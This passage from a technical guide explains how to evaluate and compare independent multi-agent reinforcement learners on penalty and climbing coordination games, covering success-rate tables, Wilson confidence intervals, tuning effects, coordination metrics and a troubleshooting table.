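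Next, the designer should vary the penalty. With no penalty, all five methods in the survey by Matignon and colleagues solved the two-agent penalty game in every run, so that version did not distinguish the methods. With a penalty of 100, one of the five never succeeded. Penalties on both sides of a rule's predicted limit help test the prediction. For a hysteretic ratio of 0.05 with fixed payoffs, the predicted limit is 3/0.05 = 60, so the designer could use penalties of 30 and 100.

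A setting that worked before can also fail when the game has more actions. A ratio of 0.05 favours *a* in the three-action game but exceeds the limit of 0.033 in the six-action game.

Results for two agents are a poor guide to results for four. In the noisy version of the larger penalty game, these percentages of runs reached a best outcome:

| Agents | Rounds per run | Ordinary Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
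|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 6 | 14 | 92 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 10 | 56 | 94 |

A designer who stopped testing at three agents would have found almost no difference between the methods. The five-agent tests used longer runs and slower cooling than the four-agent tests, so the rise from 14% with four agents to 56% with five for hysteretic learners doesn't mean that five agents are easier.

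### Scoring with exploration switched off

Exploration lowers payoffs more at a best norm than at the safe one, so it can reverse the ranking of two learners. If both agents explore at a rate of 0.1, they average 6.9 at a best norm and 6.1 at the safe norm. At a rate of 0.2, they average 4.1 and 5.1. The averages are equal at a rate of 1/7, or about 0.14.

To test whether the agents have learned a shared norm, the designer should pause learning and exploration, let each agent play its best-rated action, and record the pair of actions. In a game with one state, this takes a single round, and payoff noise doesn't affect the result. If the agents will keep exploring after deployment, the designer should also score their payoffs with exploration on, as a separate measure.

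A single score at the end of a run may not show that the agents found a norm and then lost it. In their pursuit tasks, Matignon and colleagues ran a trial without exploration after every learning trial and found that the policies of ordinary Q-learners kept changing. Wei and Luke counted the runs in which agents found the best outcome and later abandoned it. This count rose and fell with the total number of failures as they varied the temperature at which exploration stops. Agents that never find the best norm may need more exploration or optimism, while agents that find it and lose it may need to stop exploring sooner.

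### Why an average payoff misleads

Suppose two learners each complete 400 runs of the three-action game, with these results:

| Final pair of actions | Learner X | Learner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both play a, or both play c | 200 runs | 385 runs |
| Both play b | 200 runs | 0 runs |
| One plays a, the other c | 0 runs | 15 runs |
| Average payoff | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Learner X reaches a best norm half the time and otherwise ends up with a payoff of 7. Learner Y nearly always reaches a best norm, but 15 of its pairs lose 30 in every round. No run of either learner averages close to 8.5. Someone who can detect and restart a mismatched pair would prefer Y, while someone who cannot tolerate such losses would prefer X.

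The same problem arises in larger tasks. When Matignon and colleagues tested four methods on a task in which four predators had to surround a prey, the method with the best average led to about 100 captures per trial in three runs and none in the other two.

A report should therefore give the share of runs at each norm, with an interval for the uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well even when the share is close to 0 or 1. For a share p of n runs, its 95% limits are

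(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For learner X, p = 0.5 and n = 400, which gives an interval of 45% to 55%. For learner Y, p = 0.9625, which gives 94% to 98%. The intervals are far apart, so the difference in reliability is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A small test can't rule out a high failure rate, even if every run succeeds. The interval for the success rate extends down to 57% after five successes in five runs, 84% after 20 in 20, and 99.2% after 500 in 500. The n in the formula has to be the number of independent runs. A thousand rounds from one settled pair contain only one outcome, so they count as one run, as does a population of 100 agents that learn together.

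Counts of where runs ended can also reveal reporting errors. Panait and colleagues reported the average number of runs, out of 1,000, that ended at each of the nine pairs of actions. Each average is taken over ten whole numbers, so the entry of 0.001 for the fully stochastic climbing game is impossible. The table adds up to 1,000 if that entry is changed to 0.1.

### Two large comparisons

Matignon and colleagues and Wei and Luke ran the two broadest comparisons of independent learners on these games:

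| | Matignon and colleagues | Wei and Luke |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 5 | 7, one of them only for games with one state |
| Games | penalty and climbing games, plus several tasks with many states | 12, of which 4 have one state |
| Runs per result, one-state games | 500 | 10,000 |
| Rounds per run, two-agent one-state games | 1,000 to 10,000, depending on the method and game | 15,000 |
| Tuning | by trial and error, mainly of exploration | by hand and automated search, for each method and game |
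| Statistical ranking | none | yes |

Both include WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast", which changes an agent's behaviour faster when the agent is doing worse than its past average. Wei and Luke also tested SOoN ("swing between optimistic or neutral"), a method related to recursive FMQ that works in games with several states.

The next table gives the percentage of runs that reached a best outcome in the one-state games. The first figure in each cell comes from Matignon and colleagues and the second from Wei and Luke, with a dash where they did not report a test. The penalty game used a penalty of 100 in the first study and 10 in the second.

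| Method | Penalty game | Climbing, fixed payoffs | Climbing, partially stochastic | Climbing, fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 / 99.97 | 16 / 16.6 | – / 18.2 | – / 17.6 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28.2 | – / 38.7 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 82 / 74.5 | 0 / 25.6 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 3.9 | – / 3.9 | – / 6.8 |
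| FMQ | – / 100 | – / 99.6 | – / 98.6 | – / 38.9 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – | 58 / – |
| SOoN | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 99.95 | – / 87.2 |
| LMRL2 (lenient) | – / 99.99 | – / 99.99 | – / 99.3 | – / 90.2 |

When payoffs are fixed, several methods perform almost perfectly, and distributed Q-learning is the natural choice because it has a proof and few settings. When one outcome is noisy, recursive FMQ and SOoN perform best in their respective studies. When every payoff is noisy, the lenient method performs best.

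In games with several states, which algorithm does best can depend on how success is defined. Wei and Luke call a policy *correct* if agents that follow it from the start act optimally, and *complete* if it also prescribes the right actions in states those agents would never reach. In a deceptive game with random payoffs, LMRL2 found a correct policy in 9,997 of 10,000 runs but a complete one in only 548. WoLF-PHC found a correct policy in 5,897 runs and a complete one in 5,147. Completeness matters if agents might start in an unexpected state or be knocked off course. In the three-action game, the two measures are the same.

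Wei and Luke ranked the methods with the Marascuilo procedure, which compares several proportions at once, and treated methods as tied if their success rates did not differ significantly. They used a significance threshold of about 0.0026 per ranking, because many comparisons at the usual 0.05 would produce some false differences. LMRL2 was in the top group for correct policies in 11 of the 12 games and for complete policies in eight. The next-best counts were eight (SOoN) and six (distributed Q-learning).

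The large number of runs made small differences detectable. On the fully stochastic climbing game, LMRL2 leads SOoN by 2.9 percentage points, or about 6.5 standard errors. With 500 runs per method, the same lead would have been only about 1.5 standard errors.

### How much the tuning matters

How often ordinary Q-learners succeeded in the penalty game depended heavily on how fast the temperature fell, but hardly on its starting value. When Matignon and colleagues multiplied the temperature by 0.995 each round, starting temperatures of 5,000, 500 and 100 all gave a success rate of 84% or 85%.

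Wei and Luke tuned every method, which makes their comparison fairer than one between a tuned new method and untuned existing ones. On the fully stochastic climbing game, SOoN needed three changes from its defaults and LMRL2 only one. But Wei and Luke also gave every method as many rounds as the slowest one needed, which they acknowledge often helped LMRL2.

Both teams tuned each method on the same games they used to score it, so the percentages describe what each method can do when somebody already knows the best outcome. On the partially stochastic climbing game, Wei and Luke's search found that distributed Q-learning did best with an exploration rate of zero, so its 28% there probably reflects lucky first choices more than learning. A designer can avoid tuning and scoring on the same game by choosing settings at one penalty, such as 30, and scoring them unchanged at others, such as 20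 and 50.

### Why one paper cites both 93.5% and 58%

Tang and colleagues cite two results for the fully stochastic climbing game in the same paragraph. Lenient learners succeeded in more than 93.5% of trials, and recursive FMQ succeeded in 58%, the best result in a review of "all existing" independent methods. These figures don't conflict, because the review did not test lenient learners. Matignon and colleagues, who wrote it, left them out because they were hard to tune and because earlier results had supposedly shown them to be equivalent to FMQ. But Panait and colleagues had reported equivalence only on the three easier games, and had found a large advantage for lenience on the fully stochastic one.

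The two figures still don't show how large that advantage is over recursive FMQ, because the tests differed in several ways:

| | Lenient learners | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with 95% interval | 93.5% (93.0 to 94.0) | 58% (53.6 to 62.2) |
| Payoff when the first agent plays c and the second a | 5 or −5 | 8 or −8 |
| Payoff when the first agent plays c and the second b | 5 or −5, average 0 | 12 or 0, average 6 |
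| Rounds per run | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 500 |
| Exploration | fades as the agents learn | constant, about 5% per agent |

This gap is too large to be due to chance, but much of it may be due to the payoffs, which make c more tempting in the game used for recursive FMQ. In that game, the first agent averages 3.67 by playing c against a partner that chooses actions uniformly at random, compared with 1.67 in the other version. The highest payoff for c is also 12, the same as for a, instead of 10.

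Results for methods tested on both versions support this explanation. FMQ succeeded in 21% of runs with the harder payoffs in an earlier study by Matignon and colleagues, and in 38.9% with the easier payoffs in Wei and Luke's tests. Hysteretic learners went from 0% to 25.6%. On the partially stochastic game, where both studies used the same payoffs, both methods did slightly worse in Wei and Luke's tests, so better tuning or longer runs are unlikely to fully explain the higher success rates with the easier payoffs.

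The closest to a direct comparison comes from Wei and Luke, who tuned LMRL2 and SOoN and ran both on the same payoffs. LMRL2, the lenient method, scored 90.2% and SOoN scored 87.2%. Lenience therefore probably has a small advantage over methods like recursive FMQ, far less than the 35 points implied by the two cited figures. SOoN is not identical to recursive FMQ, so a proper comparison would require running recursive FMQ and a lenient learner on both payoff tables, with equal run lengths and tuning effort.

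### Measuring coordination directly

Even a correct average for a single run may not show how agents reached it. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring coordination alongside the task's payoff. They look at how often agents get in each other's way, whether agents complete joint tasks, how they divide the work, and how much effort they waste.

Their main test has agents choose tasks at different locations. If several choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. Nine learning methods, each trained with five random seeds, gave 276 comparisons between pairs of methods. In 121 of these, the average payoffs were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's, and in 31 they chose the same task at least twice as often. Ratios can make differences between small numbers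 look large, but the result shows that methods with similar payoffs can behave differently.

Cardei and colleagues also retrained three methods with an explicit penalty for such conflicts. Conflicts fell by 4% to 22%, while the payoff from the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. A conflict in this task wastes only a turn, which helps explain why having fewer of them barely changed the payoff.

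In the three-action game, the penalty for a mismatch between a and c is so large that it always shows in the average, but different patterns of play can produce the same average. Suppose partners in a large population meet at random and earn 7 on average. Everyone may be playing b, or about 96% may be playing a and 4% c, in which case 7.5% of meetings incur the mismatch penalty. The first population needs to leave the safe norm, while the second has almost reached a best norm and only needs the last few agents to switch to a. Counting the share of meetings that end in each pair of actions would distinguish the two immediately.

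A low mismatch rate doesn't prove success either, since agents at b never incur the penalty. Cardei and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated warehouse with four robots. Robots trained with one method had only 0.16% of their moves cancelled because they were in each other's way, compared with 2.27% for another method. But the first group avoided collisions largely by doing little useful work, making 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with 2.7 for the second.

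These measures require someone to decide which behaviour counts as coordination in each task. That decision is easy in the three-action game, because the nine pairs of actions cover everything that can happen in a round, but all three of the paper's test environments involve moving around a space.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Two scripted partners can narrow down most faults. A learner paired with a partner that always plays a should soon choose a. If it doesn't, the fault lies in its update rule, starting values or exploration. Against a partner that picks at random, the learner's ranking of a and b shows which way it will be pulled at the start. The table lists common symptoms and what to check:

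| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs end at b, even with fixed payoffs | The learner averages over a partner that is still exploring | See whether b ranks first against a random partner, then try more optimism or a smaller penalty |
| All runs end at b, but only with payoff noise | The learner overvalues the lucky 14 | Compare its value for b with the true average of 7, then replace the payoffs of 0 and 14 with 6 and 8 |
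| Some runs end with both agents at a, others with both at c | None, as both are best norms | Count both as successes |
| Within a run, one agent stays at a and the other at c | The agents cannot break the tie | See whether each values a and c almost equally, then add a shared rule for ties |
| Agents reach a best norm and later leave it | They still explore after their optimism has faded | Plot both agents' values over time, then repeat the run with exploration stopped earlier |
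| Values hardly move at first | An optimistic learner started with values above any payoff it can receive | Restart with the lowest possible payoff as the starting value |
| Pairs succeed but larger teams fail | Somebody explores in almost every round | Lower each agent's exploration rate so that the chance of anyone exploring stays the same |
| Success changes sharply with small changes in settings | The exploration schedule happens to suit this game | Score the same settings at other penalties and run lengths |

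If a learner overvalues an action because of a lucky reward, a longer run may be enough to correct a lenient learner, whose optimism fades over time. A distributed learner stays optimistic, so the designer has to change its update rule.
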